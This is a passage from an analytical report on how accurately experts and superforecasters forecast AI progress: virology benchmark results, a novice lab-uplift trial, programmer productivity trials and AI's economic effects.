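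If inside knowledge were the reason, we might expect other insiders to share it. Of the panel's 76 industry members, 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, but the industry group's forecasts did not differ systematically from the economists'. This is a weak test because only 20 people work at these companies and their answers are combined with those of 56 others. Still, it does not support the idea that working at a leading company leads people to forecast faster progress.

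Some people outside the AI companies forecast progress about as well as the companies' leaders. Progress has run at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario that a small research group published in 2025 to show how an especially fast transition might go. Revenue was higher than even this scenario projected. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

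Todd attributes his early errors to often forecasting something halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, but it did, and he became more accurate after correcting for this at the end of the year. His explanation also has little to do with inside information, since anyone could have extended the faster trend from public data.

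The leaders' record is less impressive on AI's economic effects. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, but so far there have been no large effects on jobs or GDP, as Todd and most other forecasters expected.

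## Virologists and biosecurity specialists on what language models can do

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is too broad to show whether specialists forecast well on their own subject. Two smaller surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute offer better evidence, because most respondents and the people who wrote the tests worked in biology or biosecurity. In the capability survey, most respondents predicted that language models would pass certain tests years later than they did. In the trial survey, respondents predicted how much language models would help beginners in a laboratory, and most expected a benefit that the experiment did not detect. Anyone who raised their forecast for the trial because the capability survey suggested that specialists underrate AI would have made it less accurate.

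### Thirteen capabilities and one epidemic

According to an article on Wish Pittsburgh, the capability survey took place between December 2024 and February 2025. Of the 46 experts surveyed, 78% had a doctorate, and nearly three-quarters had studied medicine or a branch of biology.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts and the 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then described 13 capabilities and asked how the probability would change if an evaluation in early 2026 showed that language models had each one. The median expert put the probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much, and the superforecasters' answers were similar.

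For any single forecaster, these two figures limit a third. If c is the chance that AI will match the team by early 2026, and r is the risk if it doesn't, then

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × r

Since r can't be negative, c can't be more than 20%. If r is 0.2%, c is about 8%. Group medians don't have to satisfy this equation, because each median may come from a different person, but these medians fit most respondents' view that the capabilities would arrive between 2030 and 2040.

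The institute also asked experts to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. Their median risk estimate was then 1.25%, slightly lower than the 1.5% for a high score on the virology test. The difference could easily be chance, but the estimate for making live virus should have been much higher, because that assumption is far more alarming. Perhaps respondents had a rough idea of how dangerous advanced AI might be and gave about the same answer for any worrying capability. If so, the 1.5% is weak evidence about the virology test in particular.

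The experts also thought that precautions could undo most of the increase. Their estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies stopped users from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

### The best of five teams

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, built the VCT to test whether language models can give the help a researcher gets from an experienced colleague. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search, which left 322.

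SecureBio first compared the models with individual virologists, who each answered questions on methods they had named as their specialties. The virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered.

The capability survey used a harder comparison, a team of virologists, which should do better than one virologist alone. The institute had no team scores when it asked for forecasts. The experts' answers about risk then prompted it to run, with SecureBio, what *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* calls a baselining study. That study produced the April 2025 result that o3 matched the best of five teams.

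The exact date when AI matched teams of top virologists is somewhat uncertain. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives scores of 55–61% for the latest models in 2026 and describes them as on a par with those teams. That is hard to reconcile with 43.8% for o3, unless the teams answered a different selection of questions. Even if AI matched the teams only in 2026, most respondents' forecasts were about four years too late.

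The respondents may have given dates that were too late partly because they overrated virologists. The virologists' score of 22.1% was not public when the survey took place. A respondent who assumed that a good virologist would get 80% in their own specialty would have given a late date even if they judged language models accurately. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already outscored the median virologist, so AI passed the bar for individuals about a year before anyone answered the survey. This surprised SecureBio's own staff.

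The virologists scored low in large part because the test counts an answer as right if it matches what a few experts agreed on, and a single virologist may have solved the same problem differently or never encountered it. SecureBio suggests that language models do well because they have absorbed the views of hundreds of specialists from papers and online forums. A high score therefore means that a model often agrees with the experts' consensus, which is useful in a laboratory but isn't the same as being able to carry out the work.

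### When the condition comes true

To be consistent, a forecaster who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI matched the team should have moved to about 1.5% once it did. The institute doesn't report asking the same people again, but the trial survey can serve as a rough check. It took place in or after August 2025, at least three months after o3's result, and its 77 respondents also forecast the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3%, even though the definition was now broader and counted outbreaks that caused either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

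The fivefold increase implied by the conditional forecasts therefore did not appear. These were different people, and the result would be more convincing if the same ones had answered twice. But someone could reasonably give 1.5% in advance for a world where AI matched the virologists, and then not raise their forecast that far once it had. In January 2025, a respondent who expected AI to match the virologists in the 2030s would have taken a match in early 2026 as a sign that AI in general was advancing much faster than they thought. By August they could see that a model had matched the virologists and that the world looked much as before. They might also have learned that the virologists had scored only 22%, which made the achievement less impressive.

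The 1.5% was an estimate of the risk in an imagined world where AI had passed the test. When AI did pass it, the real world differed from the imagined one in other ways that affect the risk. Policymakers who use conditional forecasts as triggers should take such differences into account.

### An experiment with 153 beginners

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a randomized trial to test whether language models help beginners do laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had hardly any laboratory experience. Seventy-six could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

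Participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The organisers told them what to achieve but not how to do it, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

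Hong and colleagues first estimated the success rates from pilot simulations to decide how many people to recruit. The table compares those estimates with the results. The outcomes for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only: expected | Internet only: actual | With models: expected | With models: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
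| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The last row represents five successful people in the internet-only group and four in the group with language models.

So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They also tracked progress at 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead at 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled the trial's five tasks, they estimated that access to AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.6, so it allows for no benefit, and they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. A modest benefit seems more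 likely than none, but the results show no sign of the large one that many people expected.

### Forecasting a level and forecasting an effect

Before the results were known, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report these medians:

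| Forecasters | Internet only | With language models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| All 47 domain experts | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

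Each respondent's answers contained two kinds of forecast: the level, which is the share of people in one group who succeed, and the effect, which is the change that language models cause. The trial's estimate of the effect is the level with models minus the internet-only level. Superforecasters were much closer on the levels. They were 1.4 points too high for the internet-only group, while the virologists were 23.4 points too high. For the group with language models, the superforecasters' error was 10.8 points and the virologists' was 34.8 points.

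The error in the effect is the difference between the errors in the two levels:

Superforecasters: 10.8 − 1.4 = 9.4 points

Virologists: 34.8 − 23.4 = 11.4 points

Virologists and superforecasters were almost equally wrong on this measure. The virologists greatly overestimated how well beginners would do, but that mistake raised both of their forecasts, so it mostly cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining difference reflects their belief that language models would help, which the superforecasters shared.

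The comparison reverses if the effect is measured as a ratio. Superforecasters expected language models to double the success rate, from 8% to 16%. Virologists expected them to raise it by a third, from 30% to 40%. The actual ratio was 0.79, so the virologists were closer. The difference in percentage points shows how many more people could complete the tasks, but a ratio is often more useful for applying the result to people with a different starting level, such as trained biologists.

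The trial is also a much better test of the forecast success rates than of the forecast effects of AI. Five of the 76 people in the internet-only group succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval of about 3% to 14% for that group's success rate. The superforecasters' 8% is inside this interval, and the virologists' 30% is far outside it. The interval for AI's effect runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which just excludes the increases both groups forecast. As a ratio, the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both the superforecasters' doubling and the virologists' increase of a third. The trial therefore shows that the virologists overestimated how often beginners succeed with only the internet, but not which group's forecast of AI's effect was further off.

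Another reason not to rely on the gaps is that the difference between two medians isn't necessarily the median of the differences that individual respondents expected. Suppose three virologists forecast 10% and 40%, 30% and 35%, and 50% and 55%. Their medians are 30% and 40%, a gap of 10 points, yet two of the three expected an effect of only 5 points. In the table, the virologists' gap is 10 points but grows to 20 when the biosecurity experts are included, so either the biosecurity experts expected a much larger effect or the gap between medians doesn't reflect what individuals expected. Parry and colleagues could settle this by publishing the median of the individual expected effects.

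### How firm is the ranking?

Superforecasters had the most accurate medians on both levels, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. None of Parry and colleagues' tests of the differences between groups was statistically significant at the 5% level, so this order is less certain than they suggest by calling it robust.

| Comparison | Forecast for | Medians | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
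| Virologists and everyone else | Internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Virologists and everyone else | With language models | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | Internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |
| Superforecasters and all experts | With language models | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |

These t-tests compare means, but the published figures are medians. A few superforecasters with very high forecasts could pull their group's mean close to the experts' without changing its median. That may be why the p-value is 0.727 even though the medians are 8.2% for superforecasters and 20% for experts. The tests therefore don't directly show whether the typical superforecaster differed from the typical expert.

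Parry and colleagues also ran a bootstrap, which does use the medians. This method repeatedly draws new samples from the respondents, picking some people more than once and leaving others out, and recalculates each group's median. The order of the three groups stayed the same in more than 75% of the samples. The order is therefore more likely than not to be real, but the result is well short of the 95% that researchers usually want.

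The makeup of the top-scoring fifth of respondents is stronger evidence about the virologists' accuracy. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule for quantile forecasts that rewards both accuracy and precision. Of the top 15, ten were superforecasters and five were biosecurity experts. None were virologists, although virologists made up 22% of the sample. If scores were unrelated to group, the top 15 would include no virologists only about 1.5% of the time.

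The evidence is somewhat weaker than this figure suggests, because Parry and colleagues chose the cut-off of a fifth after trying others. All 12 questions were also about one experiment, so a virologist who was too optimistic about beginners would have lost points on many of them for the same reason, and might do well on questions about a different experiment. The top group also included five biosecurity experts, so knowledge of the field doesn't prevent an accurate forecast.

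### Overrating beginners

The most likely explanation for the virologists' high levels is that they have forgotten how hard the work is for someone who has never done it. Virologists who have grown cells every week for ten years no longer notice most of the decisions involved. The students they supervise are a selected group with a teacher nearby, whereas the participants in the trial had no teacher.

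Hong and colleagues made this mistake too, even though they had consulted experts and run pilots. They expected nearly three times as many people in the internet-only group to succeed as actually did. Their estimate for growing cells was almost exactly right, but for assembling DNA and producing virus they expected success rates more than three times the actual ones.

Respondents may also have found it hard to combine the tasks. The share of people who complete all three can't be higher than the share who complete the hardest one, so anyone who forecast 30% for all three implied that at least 30% of beginners would produce virus without AI, and only 12% did. Some virologists might have given a lower figure if they had thought about each task separately.

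In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors writes that novices' ability had been a major point of disagreement in the field before the trial, and counts the new baseline among the trial's main benefits. Superforecasters' forecasts came close to that baseline, though they had not done this kind of work themselves. They may have started from how rarely untrained people finish difficult tasks, which would have required more knowledge of beginners than of cells.

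### Following AI from a distance

The late dates in the capability survey need a different explanation, because respondents either underrated AI or overrated virologists. Many biologists may not have been following AI. SecureBio asked some virologists who had taken part in the VCT whether a model that matched them on such problems would make them more productive, and almost all said it would. Yet all of them said they did not use language models in their work, although models that did better than most of them on the test were by then available to anyone.

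This was an informal question to a few people, and their answers can't explain the whole error. The superforecasters in the capability survey also expected the match after 2030, though they had no laboratory habits that kept them from using chatbots. Experts and superforecasters also underestimated AI benchmark scores in the 2022 tournament. Biologists' distance from AI may have added to an error that almost everyone made.

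The two surveys are consistent with the idea that virologists think highly of beginners and less highly of AI. In the trial survey, virologists gave the highest forecasts of success but expected the smallest proportional benefit from language models. However, the two surveys asked different people, and the finding that o3 had outperformed the virologists was already public by the time of the trial survey. Testing the idea would require asking the same virologists to predict both when AI would reach a benchmark result and how a trial would turn out.

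Hong and colleagues mention that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of treatments that social scientists test, a more general bias that would affect everybody. Organisers usually run a trial because they think the treatment might work, and respondents may take the trial's existence as a hint that it does.

### Why a good score did not help novices more

The two surveys were also about different things. The VCT measures how well a model answers an expert's question. In the trial, a beginner had to notice that something was wrong, describe it, judge the model's answer and then follow it by hand. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a recent language model, similarly treats the VCT as a measure of practical virology knowledge, not of the ability to complete a harmful project from start to finish.

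The Hindustan Times cites a Scale AI study in which biology novices using language models scored 28% on the VCT. That was better than the virologists' 22%, but about half of what the latest models score on their own. The novices may have used weaker models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that inexperienced users fail to draw on much of a model's knowledge, even before any lab work begins.

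Participants in the trial had similar trouble. Two-fifths of those with access to language models never uploaded an image, although most VCT questions include one. People who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access came to see the models as less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that the models would have helped. Like the participants without access, the forecasters had to imagine the models' help without trying it.

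Tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job and can't easily write down, doesn't seem to fully explain the gap between tests and laboratory work, although biologists often cite it as the reason. Growing cells depends heavily on careful technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of beginners managed it even without AI, while far fewer managed to assemble DNA, where much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right pieces and materials.

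In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) analysed participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice about those choices. A virologist might have caught the errors, but a beginner had little chance of doing so. Part of the gap was therefore due to a weakness of the models in mid-2025, which better models could remove without any improvement in people's manual skills.

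Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on inexperience to prevent misuse, since the simplest kinds need only basic laboratory skills. They also work at SecureBio, which built the VCT and has an interest in showing that its scores matter. The trial's results on growing cells partly support their argument, but the low success rate for all three tasks shows that inexperience was still a serious obstacle over eight weeks.

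### After the result

Three months after the trial survey, 65 of the 77 respondents learned the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2% overall, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the most accurate fifth. These differences were much smaller than the spread of estimates before they learned the results, when the middle half of all respondents ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

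Respondents changed their forecasts for future trials much more. They now expected that if Active Site repeated the experiment, 7% of people with language models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their forecasts for 2026 lay between 6% and 7.5%, although chance could easily move the result of such a small trial by 3 points in either direction. This close agreement suggests that most respondents started with the 5.2% from 2025 and added a little.

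The forecasters may have overcorrected, with forecasts that were too high in 2025 because they trusted the benchmarks and too low in 2026 because they trusted the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that a 2026 model recommended the right DNA pieces and assembly method, while a model from mid-2025 got both wrong. Assembling DNA was one of the two tasks that stopped most people, so better advice on it could raise the success rate well above 7%.

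The institute also asked for forecasts under more worrying results. If 25% of people with language models succeeded in 2026, compared with 5% of those without, the median forecast for an outbreak rose to 0.7%. If half of those with language models succeeded, it rose to 1.3%. In the capability survey, experts had given almost the same figure, 1.25%, if half of non-experts could make live influenza virus, a harder task than any the trial's participants attempted.

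## AI-driven research, programmer productivity and economic growth

Respondents predicting the novice laboratory trial had to judge beginners as well as language models. Forecasting whether AI will speed up its own development, and how that would affect the economy, requires broader knowledge. A forecaster needs a view on what AI systems will be able to do, how research teams will use those abilities to build better models, and how fast an economy adopts a new technology, and hardly anyone specializes in all three.

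### A threefold acceleration

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey of eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about AI that automates AI research. Five of the specialists had an advanced degree in a relevant field or had done machine learning research, and all eight had some experience forecasting AI trends.

In the central question, participants gave the probability that effective compute will grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Effective compute combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. Its growth between two models is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. For example, if the newer model uses twice the computing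 power and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

Achieving six years of progress in two is more demanding than "threefold" suggests. Suppose effective compute grew tenfold a year between 2018 and 2024, or by a factor of 10⁶ over the six years. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

Nobody can look up the answer, because no single benchmark can compare models so far apart in ability. The question instead relies on an imagined panel of experts who judge the models' economic value. Some participants still seem to have understood the concepts differently.

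| Median probability | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI outdoes human researchers on month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme societal events | Over 18% | Under 0.5% |

The extreme events included world energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19.

### Why only one gap closed

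The gap on acceleration closed because the superforecasters, who had doubted that AI would become good enough at research, gave nearly the same answer as the specialists once they assumed it had. Their median forecast was 8% without that assumption and 18% with it. Someone who held both views could give AI at most a 44% chance (8/18) of outdoing researchers on month-long projects.

The specialists hardly changed their forecasts. They may already have expected AI to manage such projects, or thought that this alone would make little difference. A stronger condition had more effect, and the specialists thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical even then.

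Another condition, that AI would beat people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, was not very informative for either group because many participants already expected it to happen by 2027. Forecasters won't change their minds much when something they thought almost certain happens, so such a condition is a poor way to find out why they disagree.

Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not bring the groups' estimates for extreme events closer together. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, but from very different starting points. If each had doubled its estimate, the specialists would have gone from 18% to 36% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 1%, which would also have doubled the gap in percentage points.

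The groups also pictured different scenarios. According to METR, the specialists generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. They also doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, citing technical and physical barriers and the likelihood that people would intervene. Specifying in the question whether AGI existed would have removed the disagreement about what the acceleration implied and shown how much the groups disagreed about AGI's effects.

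METR recruited neither group for its knowledge of energy. Doubling world energy consumption in a year would require building about as much supply as now exists, along with equipment to use it. Engineers who build power stations and economists who study energy demand know more about how fast that could happen than people who forecast AI benchmarks do. The specialists had relevant experience for the AI part of their forecast but may have had none for the energy part.

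### What can 18 people show?

The median of eight answers is the average of the fourth and fifth when ranked. A median of 20.5% could come from middle answers of 20% and 21%, or of 1% and 40%. If the eight were a random sample of AI forecasting specialists, the median answer among all such specialists would lie between the second-lowest and second-highest answers about 93% of the time. That interval could be very wide, because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on several questions.

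The specialists also weren't a random sample. People who choose to forecast AI progress probably expect it to matter more than most computer scientists do. The gap on extreme events is at least 36-fold on all four questions, so it is harder to attribute to chance than the gap on acceleration, but the same 18 people produced all four results.

METR recommends learning more about why the groups disagree before repeating the survey with a larger sample. The Forecasting Research Institute later asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel other questions about AI-driven research.

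### The programmers who thought they were faster

Researchers can already measure one part of the chain from better AI to faster research, how much AI speeds up programming. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The sixteen programmers in the trial regularly contributed to large open-source projects and had worked on them for an average of five years.

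Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The organisers then decided at random whether to allow AI for each task. When they allowed it, programmers could use any AI tool or none, and most used Anthropic models in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The programmers completed 246 tasks in total.

The organisers also described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts and asked them to forecast its result.

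| Who estimated | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | −38% |
| The programmers, in advance | −24% |
| The programmers, afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

All three groups got the direction wrong. The 95% interval for the result runs from +2% to +39%, so it barely excludes no effect but is far from all the forecasts. The programmers came closest but were still off by 43 percentage points.

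The outside economists and machine learning experts gave almost identical answers, despite their different expertise. Both groups had reason to expect a gain, because earlier experiments had found that AI sped up programmers by 21% and 56% on simpler, artificial tasks. Neither group was likely to know what it is like to work on a ten-year-old project with over a million lines of code, where the programmers already had knowledge of the code that the AI lacked. Becker and colleagues list the programmers' familiarity with the code among five likely causes of the slowdown, along with the size of the projects and the unreliability of the AI, whose suggestions programmers accepted less than 44% of the time.

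Money for accuracy didn't prevent the error. The experts forecast the ratio of the time without AI to the time with it, and most of them could earn

max(0, $50 × (1 − (true ratio − forecast ratio)²))

A forecast that AI would cut the time by 38% implies a ratio of about 1.61. The true ratio was about 0.84, so that forecast would have earned roughly $20, while a forecast of no effect would have earned about $49. The rule is also improper, as Becker and colleagues acknowledge, because the payment can't fall below zero. Once a forecast is wrong enough to earn nothing, a larger error doesn't reduce the payment.

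The programmers' forecasts were good in other respects. Their predicted times had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They also had some idea of which tasks suited AI: it did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. But they were wrong about its average effect, and finishing the tasks barely changed their minds. Although they worked with AI every day and saw how long tasks took with it, they never saw how long the same tasks would have taken without it, so they got no clear feedback on its effect.

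The programmers' optimism about AI may have helped cause the slowdown. They did not have to use AI where it was allowed, so programmers who knew it would slow them down could have worked without it, unless they preferred easier work to faster work.

### A trial that programmers no longer wanted to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that the returning programmers took 18% less time with AI (interval −38% to +9%) and the 47 new ones took 4% less (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero.

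The true time savings were probably larger, because the study lacked the programmers and tasks most likely to benefit from AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20 by hand. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this problem worse. METR considers the data only very weak evidence about how much AI now speeds programmers up.

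The economists and machine learning experts were therefore badly wrong about tools from early 2025, but their figure might be about right for some programmers a year later. Forecasters need to specify which AI tools they mean, because the effect on productivity can change within a few months.

Faster programming also doesn't speed up research by the same amount. If a researcher spends half of their time programming, an 18% saving on that half shortens a project by 9%, far short of a threefold acceleration. More recent estimates are much higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculates that AI coding agents more than double what a researcher there gets done, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR, who also work on measuring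 AI, disagree, so expertise in that field alone evidently doesn't settle how much a researcher gains from extra code.

### What economists expect from the same AI

The largest attempt to separate forecasts of AI from forecasts of its effects is a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 69 economists, 52 AI specialists and 38 superforecasters, as well as members of the public. All but two of the economists worked on AI, economic growth or technological change, so on the economic questions this is close to a topic-specific survey. Of the AI specialists, 27 came from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations.

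The survey took about eight hours, and only 3% of the experts invited completed it. The economists who did were younger and less cited than those invited, and a larger share were European. Karger and colleagues weighted their answers by experience and continent, which made little difference. Participants could win prizes for well-reasoned explanations, but not for accuracy.

Each participant gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, using scenarios much like those in the first wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. An ability counted only if AI could match people on both cost and reliability. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

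Participants then forecast annual growth in US economic output (GDP), both overall and on the assumption that each scenario had happened. These are the medians:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |

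Growth averaged 2.4% over 2021–2025, so none of the groups expected much change this decade. Even so, their 2.5% forecast is higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

The groups' growth forecasts differ most for the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, with AI specialists expecting much faster growth than economists. Over 20 years, growth of 3.5% a year doubles an economy, while 5.3% makes it 2.8 times as large. But all three groups expected nearly the same share of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 under rapid progress, between 54% and 55%, down from about 62% now.

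The economists' main reason for modest forecasts was that technologies spread slowly. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise measured productivity. They also cited trade wars, an ageing population, and shortages of energy and chips. The survey displayed historical data prominently next to the questions, which may have kept their answers too close to past growth.

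The economists expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of US work hours in 2030, up from 3.35% in 2024, while the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected 18%. The panel's own economists gave similar answers to its other members, so profession alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Nobody can score the growth forecasts until 2030 at the earliest, and the forecasts that are conditional on a scenario may never be scored. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, and if it doesn't happen, nobody will learn what growth would have been under it. Even if it does happen, a single growth figure will be little evidence of whether a forecast of 3.3% was better than one of 3.7%, since the median economist's range for that scenario ran from 1.2% to 5.5%.

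### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

The overall growth forecast can be rebuilt from its parts. With the economists' average probabilities for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, and their median growth forecasts in each,

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% ≈ 2.5%

Two economists can therefore disagree about growth because they give the scenarios different probabilities, or because they expect different growth within the same scenario. Cunningham had earlier argued that experts disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the variance of the growth forecasts into parts. For 2025–2029, most of the variance came from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a scenario made up 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are made up only 0.3%.

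The second figure is so small because economists expected growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario. The middle half of them gave that scenario a probability between 6.7% and 20%, and moving from one end of that range to the other changes an overall growth forecast by about 0.13 points. The middle half of their overall forecasts spanned a full point, from 2% to 3%.

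The 0.3% is probably too low, though. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, because participants gave full ranges only for the rapid scenario and overall. The middle half of economists put the probability of the slow scenario between 17% and 60%. That is a large disagreement about AI, but the calculation counts its effect on growth as disagreement about the economy. The effect could be about 0.26 points, still much less than one point, so the main conclusion holds for these economists.

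Disagreement about AI capabilities matters little to the economists' growth forecasts because they think that even very capable AI would add only about a percentage point to growth. This may not hold for other people. Among those who expect such systems to multiply growth, the same disagreement would produce widely different forecasts, so Cunningham could be right about them.

### Splitting a question by expertise

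In both the METR pilot and the economic survey, the larger disagreement was about what capable AI would do to the world. Estimates of extinction risk from AI show a similar pattern. An organiser who asks only for the final probability can't tell where participants disagree, or which of them know enough about the part of the question that matters most.

The alternative is to split the question and put each part to people who know it. For the chance that automated research leads to a doubling of world energy consumption in a year, the calculation would be

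P(energy doubles by this route) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

where A is that AI outdoes researchers on month-long projects, B is that effective compute then accelerates threefold, and C is that energy consumption then doubles within a year. People who build and test AI agents could forecast A. People who train large models and know the supply of chips could forecast B, and energy engineers and economists could forecast C.

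Suppose the first two groups say 40% and 20%. If the energy specialists say 5%, the result is 0.4%, but if they say 60%, it is 4.8%. The organiser then knows more work on C would be far more useful than another survey about benchmarks. Energy use could also double in other ways, which would need their own estimates.

This works only if everyone understands the conditions in the same way. In the pilot, most specialists took "threefold acceleration" to mean AGI, but many superforecasters did not, so multiplying one group's answer by the other's would have combined forecasts about different events. An energy engineer who thinks such an acceleration absurd may also answer C as if nothing else had changed. Describing what AI can do in that world, such as whether it can design power stations or run the robots that build them, would help more than giving a growth rate.

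People who know a subject may also be poor at conditional probabilities. Karger and colleagues invited participants who gave contradictory answers to revise them. Even so, between 11% and 21% of the economists' sets of forecasts, depending on the question, were inconsistent once the researchers had converted them into full distributions. The rate tended to be lower among superforecasters, so they could be useful for checking that a forecast is internally consistent, even on subjects they know little about.

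For some parts of a question, there is no suitable group to ask. The programmers knew how long their tasks would take and roughly which ones suited AI, but neither they nor the economists and machine learning experts knew whether AI saved time on average. The organisers found out only by running the trial.

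## Long-run AI risk, where specialists and superforecasters stay apart

Scoring forecasts of human extinction from AI by 2100 can't settle the disagreement between specialists and superforecasters, because nobody would be left to do the scoring after extinction, and survival would barely separate the two groups' scores. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median forecast implied a 97% chance of survival and the superforecasters' median implied 99.62%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03 to 1. Short-run accuracy can't settle the disagreement either, because it had no correlation with the participants' risk estimates.

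### The estimates from 2022

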